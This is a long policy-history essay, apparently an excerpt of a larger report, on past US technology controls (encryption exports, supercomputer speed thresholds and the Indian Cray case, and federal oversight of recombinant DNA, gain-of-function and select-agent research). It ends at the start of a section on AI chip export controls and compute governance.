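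Neither case produced a lasting judgment against the export rules, though people often credit the two cases with ending them. The appeals court withdrew the Bernstein decision in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The rehearing never took place because the government changed the rules first, and in February 2000 the Commerce Department told Bernstein he could post his code. The lawsuits probably made the government readier to compromise, since it risked a Supreme Court ruling that would have bound it permanently. They also left open how far the government can license software, which matters for proposals to license AI developers.

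### The liberalization of 2000

Vice President Al Gore announced new rules in September 1999, and they took effect on January 14, 2000. After a single technical review, companies could export mass-market products with keys of any length to almost anyone outside seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism. Programmers could post open-source code if they notified the government. American firms no longer needed a deemed-export license for foreign nationals to work on encryption. Some controls remained, mainly on sales to foreign governments and on products for protecting large communications networks, which were the NSA's most important targets.

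Several pressures had built up. Online shopping needed encryption. A House bill to free exports had 258 co-sponsors, although two committees had rewritten it to keep strict controls. Gore wanted support from Silicon Valley. Diffie and Landau also stress open-source software, which was written by loose groups of programmers around the world. If an American operating system left the country without encryption, foreigners could add it, and there was no single manufacturer to regulate. In June 2000 the European Union announced that it would end its controls on encryption exports among its members and close trading partners, and the United States soon made similar concessions.

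### Lost research, delayed products

The NSA lost control of the research. RSA spread around the world within months, and the agency had no way to recall it. By 1994, according to the agency's own history, developers in 33 countries had produced some 1,952 cryptographic products. Two groups of Americans also reinvented the central idea that GCHQ was hiding, so secrecy gave the British and American agencies a few years' lead at most.

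The success of export control is harder to judge. Diffie and Landau write that it prevented the widespread use of cryptography for forty of its fifty years. They opposed the policy, so this is a notable concession, but it may overstate the controls' effect. For most of those forty years, few private customers wanted encryption. Inman himself recalled that good systems became available and "there was no demand". Secure systems were also hard to build, and buyers gained little unless the people they communicated with had them too. Most web pages still loaded without encryption for more than a decade after the rules changed.

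The delay is clearest in web browsers. Netscape had a version with 128-bit keys by the mid-1990s, but ordinary foreign customers generally could not get it legally until 2000, about five years later. During those years, people were first beginning to type credit card numbers into websites. For email and telephones, the delay may have been shorter, or other obstacles may have mattered more.

Those five years helped the NSA. An interception system must decide in a fraction of a second whether to record a message, and even weak encryption interferes with this if enough people use it. So the agency benefited from encryption being rare as well as from short keys. American companies lost sales, and ordinary users had weaker security. Some of that weakness outlasted the rules. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the old export-grade keys, because programmers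 had never removed them.

Inman later changed his mind about the priorities. Foreign governments had adopted the new methods more slowly than he had feared, so the damage to eavesdropping was smaller than the NSA had predicted. Meanwhile, foreign hackers had stolen parts of the design of the F-35 fighter jet from poorly protected computers. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that if he faced the decision again, he would want to know how quickly the researchers could get their systems into use.

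## Supercomputers: export licenses set by computing speed

The American government required an export license for any computer above a set speed, much as it did for encryption keys above a set length. The computer rule was easier to enforce than the encryption rule, because each supercomputer cost millions of dollars, only a few companies made them, and nobody could copy one over a telephone line. It worked well until the late 1980s. Ordinary computers then became so fast that the government raised the threshold nearly a thousandfold in ten years. The computer rule is the closest precedent for the controls on AI chips since 2022, which also set performance thresholds and sort countries into groups.

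### CoCom and the agreement with Japan

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. Its members kept a common list of controlled goods and could block one another's exports. Until the mid-1980s nearly every computer sale to a communist country needed the Commerce Department's approval, according to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart 1995), a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense departments. Approval depended partly on politics. President Ford's administration let Control Data sell large computers to the Soviet oil and gas industries, while the Carter and Reagan administrations canceled several sales over human rights and the invasion of Afghanistan.

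Personal computers made such broad control impossible. Manufacturers around the world were producing millions of them, so in January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted its controls on the first group, including the IBM PC-XT. It still controlled the fastest machines, which Japanese companies had also begun to make. Under a 1984 agreement, the United States and Japan coordinated their supercomputer sales to other countries, including non-communist ones that CoCom did not cover. For seven years they worked from a list of about ten machines and did not publish the agreement's terms. American manufacturers came to see the decisions as arbitrary. In 1991 the two governments replaced the list with a speed threshold, and each got thirty days to review the other's license applications.

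CoCom dissolved in 1994, partly because its members no longer agreed on which countries the export controls should target. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, is voluntary, so a member may sell a computer that another member has refused to sell.

### How officials measured speed

The 1991 threshold used a measure called composite theoretical performance, which CoCom had adopted the year before. It estimates the most operations a computer's processors could complete each second, adjusted for the length of the numbers they handle. The unit is MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. An Intel Itanium processor had a rating of 6,500 MTOPS. A server with 32 of them had a rating of about 190,000, somewhat less than the 208,000 sum of their individual ratings.

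An exporter could calculate the rating for almost any design from the hardware's specifications, without running any software. But the rating largely left out how quickly a machine fetched data from memory or passed it between processors. Two computers with the same rating could therefore run a real problem, such as a weather forecast, at very different speeds.

### Country tiers and rising thresholds

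In October 1995 President Clinton announced a new system that sorted countries into four tiers. *Building on the Basics* supplied much of the reasoning. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress, describe the rules that took effect in January 1996:

- Tier 1, which included Western Europe, Japan and Canada, could buy any computer without a license.
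- Tier 2, which included South America, South Korea and much of Southeast Asia, needed a license above 10,000 MTOPS.
- Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and the Middle East, needed a license above 2,000 MTOPS for military or weapons users and above 7,000 for everyone else.
- Tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and North Korea, could not buy American computers at all.

In tier 3, the seller had to judge whether a buyer was military. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* that several fast computers reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a Chinese military user without licenses in 1997. That November, Congress required sellers to notify the Commerce Department before exporting any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to tier 3. If the Commerce, State, Defense or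 Energy Department objected within ten days, the sale needed a license. The president could raise the 2,000 MTOPS threshold only after giving Congress a written justification and waiting six months.

The table is based on McLoughlin and Fergusson. The first two figures applied before there were tiers, and the rest applied to civilian buyers in tier 3.

| Date | License needed above (MTOPS) | Multiple of previous threshold |
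|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 |

The threshold doubled about once a year on average, but it did not change for three and a half years after January 1996, then rose five times in thirty months. The later increases came quickly because the administration had promised in July 1999 to review the policy every six months (Federal Register, 2000). From August 2000, military and civilian buyers in tier 3 had the same limit.

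### Conditions on a sale

A license for a supercomputer often came with conditions on how the buyer used it. The supplier might have to guard the machine around the clock, limit who could enter the room, or run software that logged every job for officials to review. The conditions depended on the buyer's country. Under the 1992 rules, Britain and France faced minimal requirements, South Korea and Sweden had to follow a written security plan, and some other countries also needed their governments to certify the arrangements. Manufacturers also relied on their own service engineers, who visited regularly and could notice suspicious use.

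Guards and logs were practical for a few dozen machines. As sales grew, the government relied more on visits after delivery. GAO's 1998 report *Export Controls* points out that such a visit could confirm where a computer was but not what its owner did with it. China allowed no visits until 1998, and in January 2002 a Commerce Department official told Congress that about 700 inspections were overdue, some for computers that no longer needed controls.

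### India's Cray and the PARAM program

In the mid-1980s, India wanted at least two supercomputers to forecast the monsoon. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reported that a supercomputer could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, while slower machines took more than 150 hours. American officials worried that the technology would reach the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier, or that India would use it to design nuclear weapons. They wanted Americans to operate the machine and be able to inspect it without warning. India refused both as violations of its sovereignty. After a year of deadlock, negotiators reached a tentative agreement in December 1986 that reportedly dropped both demands.

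Choosing the machine took most of another year. India asked for the two-processor Cray XMP-24 but in October 1987 settled for the single-processor XMP-14 at $20 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. An Indian minister told the Rajya Sabha (1987), the upper house of parliament, that the XMP-14 met India's needs and used processors identical to the XMP-24's. The meteorologist Jagdish Shukla later called it "a very ordinary computer" sold at full price, as quoted in ThePrint's *Indian-born scientist wrote to Obama on fossil fuel lobby*.

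*Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that the Cray went to a weather center in Delhi, where the United States supervised security until 1994. An American-appointed gatekeeper checked who came in and what they ran. In 1992 the Times of India reported that the center had turned away engineers with urgent calculations for a combat aircraft and missiles, so the restrictions did what Washington intended. But they also deterred civilian users. According to Geospatial World, India's space agency ruled out the Cray because of the gatekeeper, even though the agency's own computer needed 8 hours to process one radar image from a European satellite.

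Cray built a $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but this second sale failed. American officials argued over safeguards for two years, and India gave up in December 1992. Auerbach (1993) reported in *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* that Cray was using the machine to test spare parts in a Wisconsin factory. By then its technology was 11 years old, and nobody else wanted the machine.

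India had meanwhile started building its own supercomputers. The government gave its new Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) three years and 300 million rupees to build a machine that could do a billion floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with decimal points) a second, according to C-DAC's *Supercomputing in India*. C-DAC lacked the factories to make fast processors, so it linked many ordinary ones that anyone could buy. It delivered the first 64-processor PARAM in 1991. A 1992 model, which combined Intel chips with British ones called transputers, had a peak speed of 1.5 billion operations a second. Auerbach reported that a PARAM cost about $350,000 and that the latest model was 28 times as powerful as the Cray India had agreed to buy. By 1995 C-DAC had installed more than 30 PARAMs in India and other countries, including Russia.

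The comparison with the Cray overstates PARAM's abilities. Many linked processors are fast only on problems that divide into nearly independent parts, and weather forecasting does not divide easily. India had reasons besides the export rules to build its own machines, including the price of foreign ones, and its engineers had made a small parallel computer in 1986, before the Cray sale. Still, the refusals gave India a strong reason to fund the program, and the controls did not stop it from buying the necessary parts.

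### The Stanford test

Goodman and colleagues asked when a speed threshold can still be enforced and is still worth enforcing. They set three conditions:

1. Some important military work must require very fast computers.
2. Countries of concern must have the skill to do that work.
3. Sellers and officials must be able to keep track of the machines.

The third condition sets a minimum for the threshold. Small, cheap computers are hard to track, particularly if dealers sell them and owners resell them. Company estimates of how many machines a manufacturer could track ranged from about 200 to several thousand. Computers that owners could expand themselves were also hard to control. A buyer could get a small version below the threshold for a few hundred thousand dollars, then plug in more processors until the computer was well above the threshold. Goodman and colleagues judged that a model of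 this kind became impossible to control about two years after it went on sale.

In mid-1995 they put the speed of the fastest uncontrollable machines at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. Above that level, one group of military uses, mostly weapons research and design, began at about 7,000, and another, which included defense against anti-ship missiles, began at about 10,000. A threshold between 5,000 and 7,000 therefore met all three conditions. The government's 1996 limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 was 7,000, the top of that range.

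But the authors expected the uncontrollable level to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997, and more than 16,000 before 2000. If they were right, the 7,000 limit became unenforceable within two years, yet the government kept it until the summer of 1999, even though the authors had advised a review at least once a year.

By 2002 the threshold had also risen above the computing power needed for the military uses it was meant to restrict. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, simulating a nuclear blast took 10,457 to 21,125 MTOPS, three-dimensional modeling for nuclear weapons took 46,000 to 76,000, and analyzing sound from several lines of underwater microphones took at least 120,000. Once the limit was 190,000, a buyer in China could get enough power for any of these without a license. Some military work had needed far less power. American engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray rated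 at 958 MTOPS.

### Fast desktops and clusters

The best-known sign of trouble was Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer released in the fall of 1999. Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, said the government classified it as a supercomputer and barred Apple from exporting it to more than 50 countries. A television commercial showed it surrounded by tanks, according to Freethink's *When the Mac was a “munition”*.

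The story is partly true. The 450-megahertz G4 had a rating of 2,775 MTOPS, above the 2,000 limit for military buyers in tier 3. But the limit for civilian buyers had risen to 12,300 on August 3, under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999), so sales to them did not need a license. Apple's problem was the 1997 notification law, which still applied above 2,000 MTOPS. A seller could wait for objections before shipping a $10 million Cray, but this was hardly workable for a computer sold in shops. An Associated Press report quoted in MacRumors' *Apple's Super Computer* (2000) says Apple could not market the G4 in those countries until January 2000, when the notification level rose. The G4 was never legally a munition, since computers came under the Commerce Department's rules for dual-use goods.

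By 2004 a new desktop computer was typically rated at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, or 30 to 60 times the speed that defined a supercomputer in 1992. Governments could not have enforced a threshold that covered such machines.

Clusters were a different problem, because every computer in one could be legal to export. A laboratory could connect ordinary workstations with standard network equipment and free software, much as the PARAM engineers had connected chips. In 1995 Goodman and colleagues found that about 16 workstations could match a much more expensive machine on many tasks. But the connections between workstations were 10 to 100 times worse than those inside a supercomputer, so clusters did poorly when processors had to exchange data constantly. American officials still disagreed about clusters in 2002. The State Department said they had made export controls ineffective, while a Defense Department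 analysis had concluded that they could not replace a single fast machine.

The last large increase, to 190,000 MTOPS, was harder to justify. Ordinary hardware had made the old limits of 2,000 and 7,000 pointless, but it had not yet reached the new one. The administration told Congress that ten companies would soon make 32-processor Itanium servers of about that speed. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that only one of them, Unisys, was doing so in May 2002, and that officials had relied on what the industry told them.

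In December 2005 the Wassenaar members approved a new measure of computing speed that counted only floating-point operations on numbers at least 64 bits long. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reports that the United States had switched to this measure by June 2006 but kept its country tiers.

### Time gained against weapons programs

Defenders of the controls argued that delaying a country was useful even if it eventually got the computing power. Gary Milhollin, director of the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, said India's need to build its own supercomputer vindicated the policy. He told Auerbach that "just because somebody can make a pistol on his own" was no reason to sell him an assault rifle.

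The Cold War record supports this argument best. Goodman and colleagues found few cases in which communist countries covertly obtained and used Western supercomputers. The Elbrus-2, the most powerful Soviet machine in series production, could do 94 million floating-point operations a second in the mid-1980s, while the American Cray-1 could already do 160 million in 1976. The Soviet Union was therefore about ten years behind, though its weak electronics industry explains much of the gap.

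For nuclear weapons, supercomputers mattered most to countries that had already tested bombs, because simulations depend on data from real explosions. A country with such data can use a fast computer to improve its warheads with fewer tests. Russia had tested bombs, and its atomic energy ministry wanted American supercomputers. The ministry first said they were for environmental modeling, but the minister later admitted that one of them would help "confirm the reliability" of the nuclear arsenal, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Says “No” to Supercomputers for Russia’s Nuclear Weapon Labs*. The United States refused. Russia then reportedly got 16 IBM computers by evading the rules and installed them at the laboratory that had designed the Soviet hydrogen bomb. After two years of negotiations, it agreed to move them to a commercial center, which opened in 1999.

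GAO reported in 1998 that tier 3 countries could not readily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from manufacturers outside the United States, and that Russian, Chinese and Indian machines were probably limited. This is consistent with the Stanford study, which mainly covered American computers that reached these countries through dealers and resale.

In *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies*, Gallagher, Rand and colleagues (2023) similarly argue that export denial in general since the Cold War has slowed determined governments but rarely stopped them, and has encouraged them to develop their own technology. In India the delay was short. C-DAC delivered its first PARAM four years after the compromise over the XMP-14, and India tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The controls may have made it harder for Indian engineers to refine warheads and missiles,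 but a first atomic bomb did not require a supercomputer, since American scientists had designed theirs with slide rules.

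## Dangerous biology: rules attached to research grants

An agency that pays for research can set conditions on the money, usually without a new law. The American government has relied heavily on this method in biology. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, has attached safety rules for genetic engineering to its grants since 1976. Since 2014 the government has also twice stopped paying for experiments that might make a pathogen (a disease-causing microbe) more dangerous. Grant conditions are easier to enforce than export licenses because the agency already knows who the researchers are, where they work and what they plan to do. But they apply only to researchers who want the money. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human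 pathogens takes place in the private sector.

### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists have combined from different organisms. A few laboratories learned to make it in the early 1970s, and some of the scientists involved feared that a harmless bacterium carrying genes from a tumor virus might infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiments until somebody had assessed the danger. They also asked NIH to set up a committee to write safety guidelines. The letter had no legal force, but nobody in this small field seems to have defied it openly. It could not restrain the secret germ weapons program that the Soviet Union was building up at the time.

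About 150 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. They agreed to end the moratorium, to match the precautions for each experiment to its likely risk, and to keep postponing a few experiments that seemed too dangerous for any existing laboratory. In June 1976, NIH turned this plan into guidelines that set four levels of laboratory containment, from ordinary good practice to sealed rooms. For riskier work, the guidelines also required weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. Each university had to set up a committee to check on its own researchers.

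A university that ignored the guidelines risked losing its NIH grants. Other federal agencies soon applied the same rules to the research they paid for, but companies spending their own money did not have to follow them. In 1977, members of Congress introduced a series of bills that would have applied the rules to everyone. Many scientists lobbied against the bills, and none passed. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, however, made the guidelines compulsory for all such research in the city.

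Most companies said they would follow the guidelines anyway. They hoped to prevent a federal law, and a firm that ignored the accepted rules would have had trouble defending itself in court after an accident. They worried mainly that registering a project would reveal their plans to competitors. In 1980 NIH set up a voluntary program in which a company could register its safety committee and submit projects for review, with protection for trade secrets. Companies that stayed out faced no penalty from NIH.

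NIH began relaxing the rules in 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments from them. The main reason was that specialists had concluded the standard laboratory strain of bacteria could not become an epidemic germ, tests designed to find hazards had found little, and nobody could trace an illness to the research. Commercial pressure also contributed. In 1978 a Harvard group took its work on the human insulin gene to a British military laboratory because it could not get access to a suitable room in the United States. Genentech, a California start-up, avoided the strictest rules by using chemically made DNA, and announced that September that it had produced human insulin.

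NIH could loosen its rules as the evidence came in because it did not have to ask Congress. The speed threshold for supercomputers, by contrast, stayed the same for years after officials had reason to raise it. The disadvantage was that NIH judged the safety of research it also existed to promote, much as the Atomic Energy Commission did with reactors.

The guidelines are still in force, as a condition of award for NIH-supported institutions that do this kind of research (NIH, 2026). In August 2026 the agency proposed a replacement that would cover nearly all laboratory work with biohazards, including unaltered natural germs. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the new policy would apply to every such project at an institution that receives any NIH money, even if someone else pays for the project. The agency also asked how to encourage voluntary compliance at institutions it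 does not fund, the same problem it had with companies in 1980.

### The bird flu papers

Gain-of-function research, as policymakers use the term, is work that may make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. It became a public issue in 2011, when two NIH-funded groups, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, reported that they had made a form of the bird flu virus H5N1 that could spread through the air between ferrets, in which flu behaves much as it does in people. H5N1 had killed about 60 percent of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from one person to another.

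NIH had approved both projects, and the dispute began only when the groups wanted to publish. In December 2011 a federal advisory board asked the journals Science and Nature to leave out important details, although it had no power to compel them. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day halt to such work to allow time for debate, but the halt lasted a year. The board changed its mind in March after seeing revised papers, and both came out in full that spring and summer.

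The Dutch government used export law, a stronger tool than the American funder had. It told the Rotterdam group that sending its paper to an American journal required an export license. The group's leader, Ron Fouchier, applied under protest and got one. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether a scientific paper can be an export.

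In March 2012 the American government issued its first policy on "dual use research of concern", meaning biology that others could misuse to cause serious harm. It told funding agencies to look for such work among the projects they supported. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* describes two more documents that followed in February 2013, just after the researchers ended their halt. From then on, officials were supposed to consider the danger before funding an experiment instead of after it produced results.

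### The 2014 pause and the 2017 reviews

In October 2014, after several accidents at government laboratories, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS more transmissible or more harmful. It also asked everyone already doing such work to stop voluntarily, whoever was paying. NIH sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects that might be affected. Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* reports that NIH's director, Francis Collins, told The New York Times that the pause had in the end affected 21 projects, 10 of which later received exceptions. The other 11 could not go ahead as planned, though some of those researchers could spend their grants on other work in the meantime.

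Officials still had to decide which experiments the pause covered. One 2014 grant paid for work on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. Critics later said the pause should have stopped that work. Others replied that the original virus could already infect human cells and that the altered ones were no better at it. NIH reportedly concluded that the project did not meet the criteria for the pause or for the review process that replaced it, according to the Congressional Research Service.

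NIH lifted the pause on December 19, 2017, when its parent department, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), began reviewing the riskiest proposals. A proposal first had to pass ordinary scientific review. If the funding institute thought the work was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that might cause a pandemic, it referred the proposal to an HHS group, which weighed the risks against the benefits and could recommend funding, changes or refusal. *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, from CIDRAP, a University of Minnesota news service, reports that experts welcomed the process but said it did not settle how to publish the results responsibly.

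The group had reviewed only four projects by 2024. The HHS preparedness office (ASPR) lists the results on its *Research Reviews* page. In 2018, the group accepted two bird flu projects that the pause had interrupted, after recommending changes to reduce the risks. The other two were referred in 2019 and 2024, and the group found their enhanced-pathogen work unacceptable as proposed. NIH funded the rest of the 2019 project but none of the 2024 one.

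The small number of referrals is more troubling than the results. NIH supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the agents covered by its dual-use policies, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). Most of these would not have created a potential pandemic germ, so the total is a poor measure of how many cases HHS should have seen. But GAO had already found that HHS never defined "reasonably anticipated", so the department could not be sure it was seeing every proposal it should. The institute that wanted to fund the work also decided whether to send it for review. No other federal department set up a comparable process.

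### From the 2024 policy to the 2026 ban

In May 2024 the White House replaced its separate policies on dual-use research and enhanced pathogens with a single policy, due to take effect a year later. The new policy would have sent more experiments to special review, though fewer than an earlier proposal, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long called for tighter controls, gave it an A minus. He thought it was much clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the public would not learn more about individual projects.

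On May 5, 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. It directed agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House science office 120 days to write a new policy. NIH suspended projects in June. The deadline passed in September without a published policy. Reason (2025) reported that critics of the research worried the administration would never impose real limits. Researchers with suspended grants did not know what rules they would eventually have to meet.

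The new policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on July 20, more than ten months late. It bans federal money for work that seeks any of seven outcomes, or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one, if serious harm to society could follow. The outcomes include making a germ more harmful, helping it spread or resist treatment, changing which species it infects, and bringing back an extinct one. The ban also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. The policy applies to any microbe, toxin or infectious material that can cause harm, while most earlier rules applied to listed germs or to those that might cause a pandemic.

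A scientist who applies for a federal grant must now go through several steps:

1. The scientist states in writing whether the project is dangerous gain-of-function research or could potentially become so.
2. An official at the university certifies that the application is accurate.
3. If the project might qualify, the scientist and a university committee analyze its risks and benefits, and add a plan for avoiding the banned outcomes if the agency is considering funding it.
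4. A new independent body reviews the plan, within 90 days if practicable, and makes a recommendation to the agency.

The new body may also audit up to a quarter of statements declaring that a project raises no concern. A scientist or university that breaks the rules can lose current funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. Grant agreements must also make compliance "material" to payment, so violations can lead to claims under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government. Purely computational work, including designing new organisms on a computer, is exempt unless it involves a country or institution on the government's list of concern.

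The policy also bars federal money for life sciences research in countries of concern. A funder can control work abroad that domestic law usually cannot, because a foreign laboratory that wants an American grant has to accept American conditions. Cutting off the grant ends that control, and the laboratory no longer has to report its results to NIH.

The new system was not yet fully working in late 2026. Agencies had until October 18 to set up the review body and until November 17 to issue detailed guidance, although another passage of the policy gives them 180 days, until mid-January 2027. ASPR says a federally funded research center will run the review body and that details will follow. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) told researchers in July that suspended projects would stay suspended until NIH set its own requirements, and by early December NIH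 did not appear to have done so.

### The complaint about vague definitions

Many scientists say the rules stop harmless work because nobody can tell in advance what they cover. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that about half of the 40 projects suspended since 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the others studied antibodies. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, told Huxiu's source that the policy was meant to chill all research on infectious disease. Lipsitch wants strict controls but said the policy could range "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The microbiologists' society ASM (2026) warned that stopping research in such broad categories would weaken the country's response to outbreaks.

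The wording supports this complaint. A project with a "substantial risk" of a banned outcome cannot get federal money, while one that "could potentially" lead to the same outcome can go to review. Resistance to a useful treatment is one of the seven outcomes, so a biologist who studies how tuberculosis becomes resistant to a drug must judge both how likely that outcome is and whether serious harm to society could follow. The policy excludes outcomes that experts consider technically possible but highly unlikely. Still, someone who could lose five years of funding for a wrong answer may prefer to study something else.

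Officials reply that the policy will simplify the rules. ASPR calls it "a single, clear standard" and says it is not intended to impede basic research or the development of medicines. Supporters of tighter rules can also argue that past reviewers approved nearly everything they saw. There is some evidence for this, since Food and Drug Administration officials told GAO that they had not refused funding or approval for any pathogen project because of its risks. But the claim is wrong for the most dangerous category, enhanced pathogens, where the HHS group found the work unacceptable in two of its four cases. It is also a weak defense of the 2026 policy, because a high approval rate under case-by-case review is little evidence for or against an outright ban.

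The amount of valuable knowledge lost to the restrictions is harder to estimate. GAO interviewed eight specialists for its 2026 report, and seven said that gain-of-function research of concern had advanced the understanding of pathogens. They split four to four on whether it had helped produce vaccines or treatments. Seven also said it could pose safety or security risks. GAO found no outbreak in the literature it reviewed that had definitely come from such research, although one specialist was convinced that the COVID-19 pandemic had. The research has real, mostly indirect benefits, and its possible harm is enormous but very uncertain. Careful review of individual projects is therefore more suitable than a broad ban, provided that the risky projects reach the reviewers.

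### Select agents: licenses for laboratories

The United States regulates the most dangerous germs and toxins separately, whether or not a laboratory receives grants. A 2002 law, passed after someone mailed anthrax to politicians and journalists, requires every laboratory that possesses, uses or transfers one of these "select agents" to register with the government. The list includes Ebola, anthrax and dangerous forms of bird flu. HHS and the Department of Agriculture run the program, inspect laboratories and can refuse or withdraw a registration. Possessing a listed germ without registration is a crime.

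The program also vets individuals. Before anyone may handle a select agent, the FBI checks criminal, immigration and security records for disqualifying facts, such as a serious criminal conviction. The check is narrower than the one for a security clearance, and many foreigners can pass it. As elsewhere, vetting can fail to stop insiders. The FBI concluded in 2008 that an Army scientist, Bruce Ivins, had sent the anthrax letters. He kept working with anthrax for years after the new checks began, and died before any trial.

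The law covers companies and universities alike, but only for germs on the list. Officials can add to it, as they did in November 2021 with certain combinations of the viruses that cause SARS and COVID-19, but a newly altered germ may fall outside the list until they act. Under the program, officials mainly check whether a laboratory is secure and its staff are eligible. Only a few kinds of experiments need approval in advance, so officials rarely consider whether a project is worth its risk, which was the main question in the NIH reviews.

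### A privately funded project

Suppose a small company in Ohio wants to study whether a genetically altered strain of bird flu could spread more easily among mammals. Its investors are paying for the work, it has no federal grants, and the strain is a select agent. The table shows what each set of rules would require of the company.

| Rules | Effect on the company |
|---|---|
| 1974 moratorium | A request to wait, if the work was of a kind the letter covered |
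| NIH guidelines, since 1976 | None, unless it chooses to follow them |
| 2014 funding pause | A request to stop voluntarily |
| 2017 review process | None |
| 2024 policy | None, because it has no federal funding |
| 2025 executive order | None, because it has no federal money to suspend |
| 2026 policy | Encouragement to set up its own review; refusing may count against it if it later seeks federal money |
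| Select agent rules | It must register, pass inspections and have its staff vetted |

Only the select agent rules can stop this project. If the virus were not on the list, the company would face little beyond workplace safety rules and any state or local law. It could still choose to follow the NIH guidelines, as most genetic engineering firms did around 1980, particularly if it wanted a federal contract or hoped to work with a university. A company with a rich and patient backer would have less reason to follow them. Conditions on grants to AI researchers would leave the same gap, since private money pays for most of the leading models.

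More rules would apply if the company paid a university that receives NIH funding to do the same work. The university would have to follow the NIH guidelines. Under the 2026 policy, it would also have to check the project against the government's definitions and report any potential gain-of-function work to its main federal funder every year. But the policy only encourages universities to stop dangerous work that has no federal funding, so the university could let the project continue.

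The government acknowledges the gap in a footnote to the 2026 policy, which says that stopping all such research in the United States would take a new law. The footnote leaves further measures on private work to a group of officials from several agencies. GAO has repeatedly recommended that a single federal body assess the combined risk from high-containment laboratories, including privately funded ones, but nobody had acted on this by December 2025. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the same limit in a new policy on screening orders for custom DNA, and calls on Congress to extend the policy to all buyers. In March 2025, members of both houses of Congress introduced bills for an independent board to approve high-risk biology, but the board would have decided only which projects could receive federal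 money.

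## AI chips: export controls since 2022

A company that pays for its own research can ignore the conditions on federal grants, but it still depends on suppliers for its chips. Since October 2022, the US government has required a license to send the fastest AI chips to China, to limit the models that Chinese companies and the Chinese military can train and run. It tightened the rules repeatedly until early 2025 and has mostly loosened them since, although Congress was moving to tighten them again in December 2026.

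### Why governments chose chips

A developer needs data, algorithms, compute and skilled people to build an AI model. A few researchers had pointed to compute as a means of control by 2018, but Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, made the first full statement of the case. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm at almost no cost, while a chip is an object that somebody has to manufacture and deliver. They list four properties that make compute easier to govern than the other inputs:

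- It is detectable. Training a frontier model can take thousands of specialized chips in a large data center that uses a great deal of power.
- It is excludable, because a seller can refuse to hand over a chip.
- It is quantifiable. Officials can count chips and calculate how fast they are.
- Very few firms supply it. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits.

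The argument is stronger for data centers than for single chips. A data center that draws as much power as a town is hard to hide, but a server with eight AI chips fits on a pallet, and a smuggler can send it through several countries. Developers can also rent chips over the Internet, a problem that doesn't arise in controlling uranium.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips, some dangerous specialized models need little compute, and controls give the excluded country a reason to smuggle chips or build its own. They recommend exempting small-scale computing and regularly reviewing the list of controlled chips, much as the Stanford group advised for supercomputers in 1995.

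### The rules of 2022 and 2023

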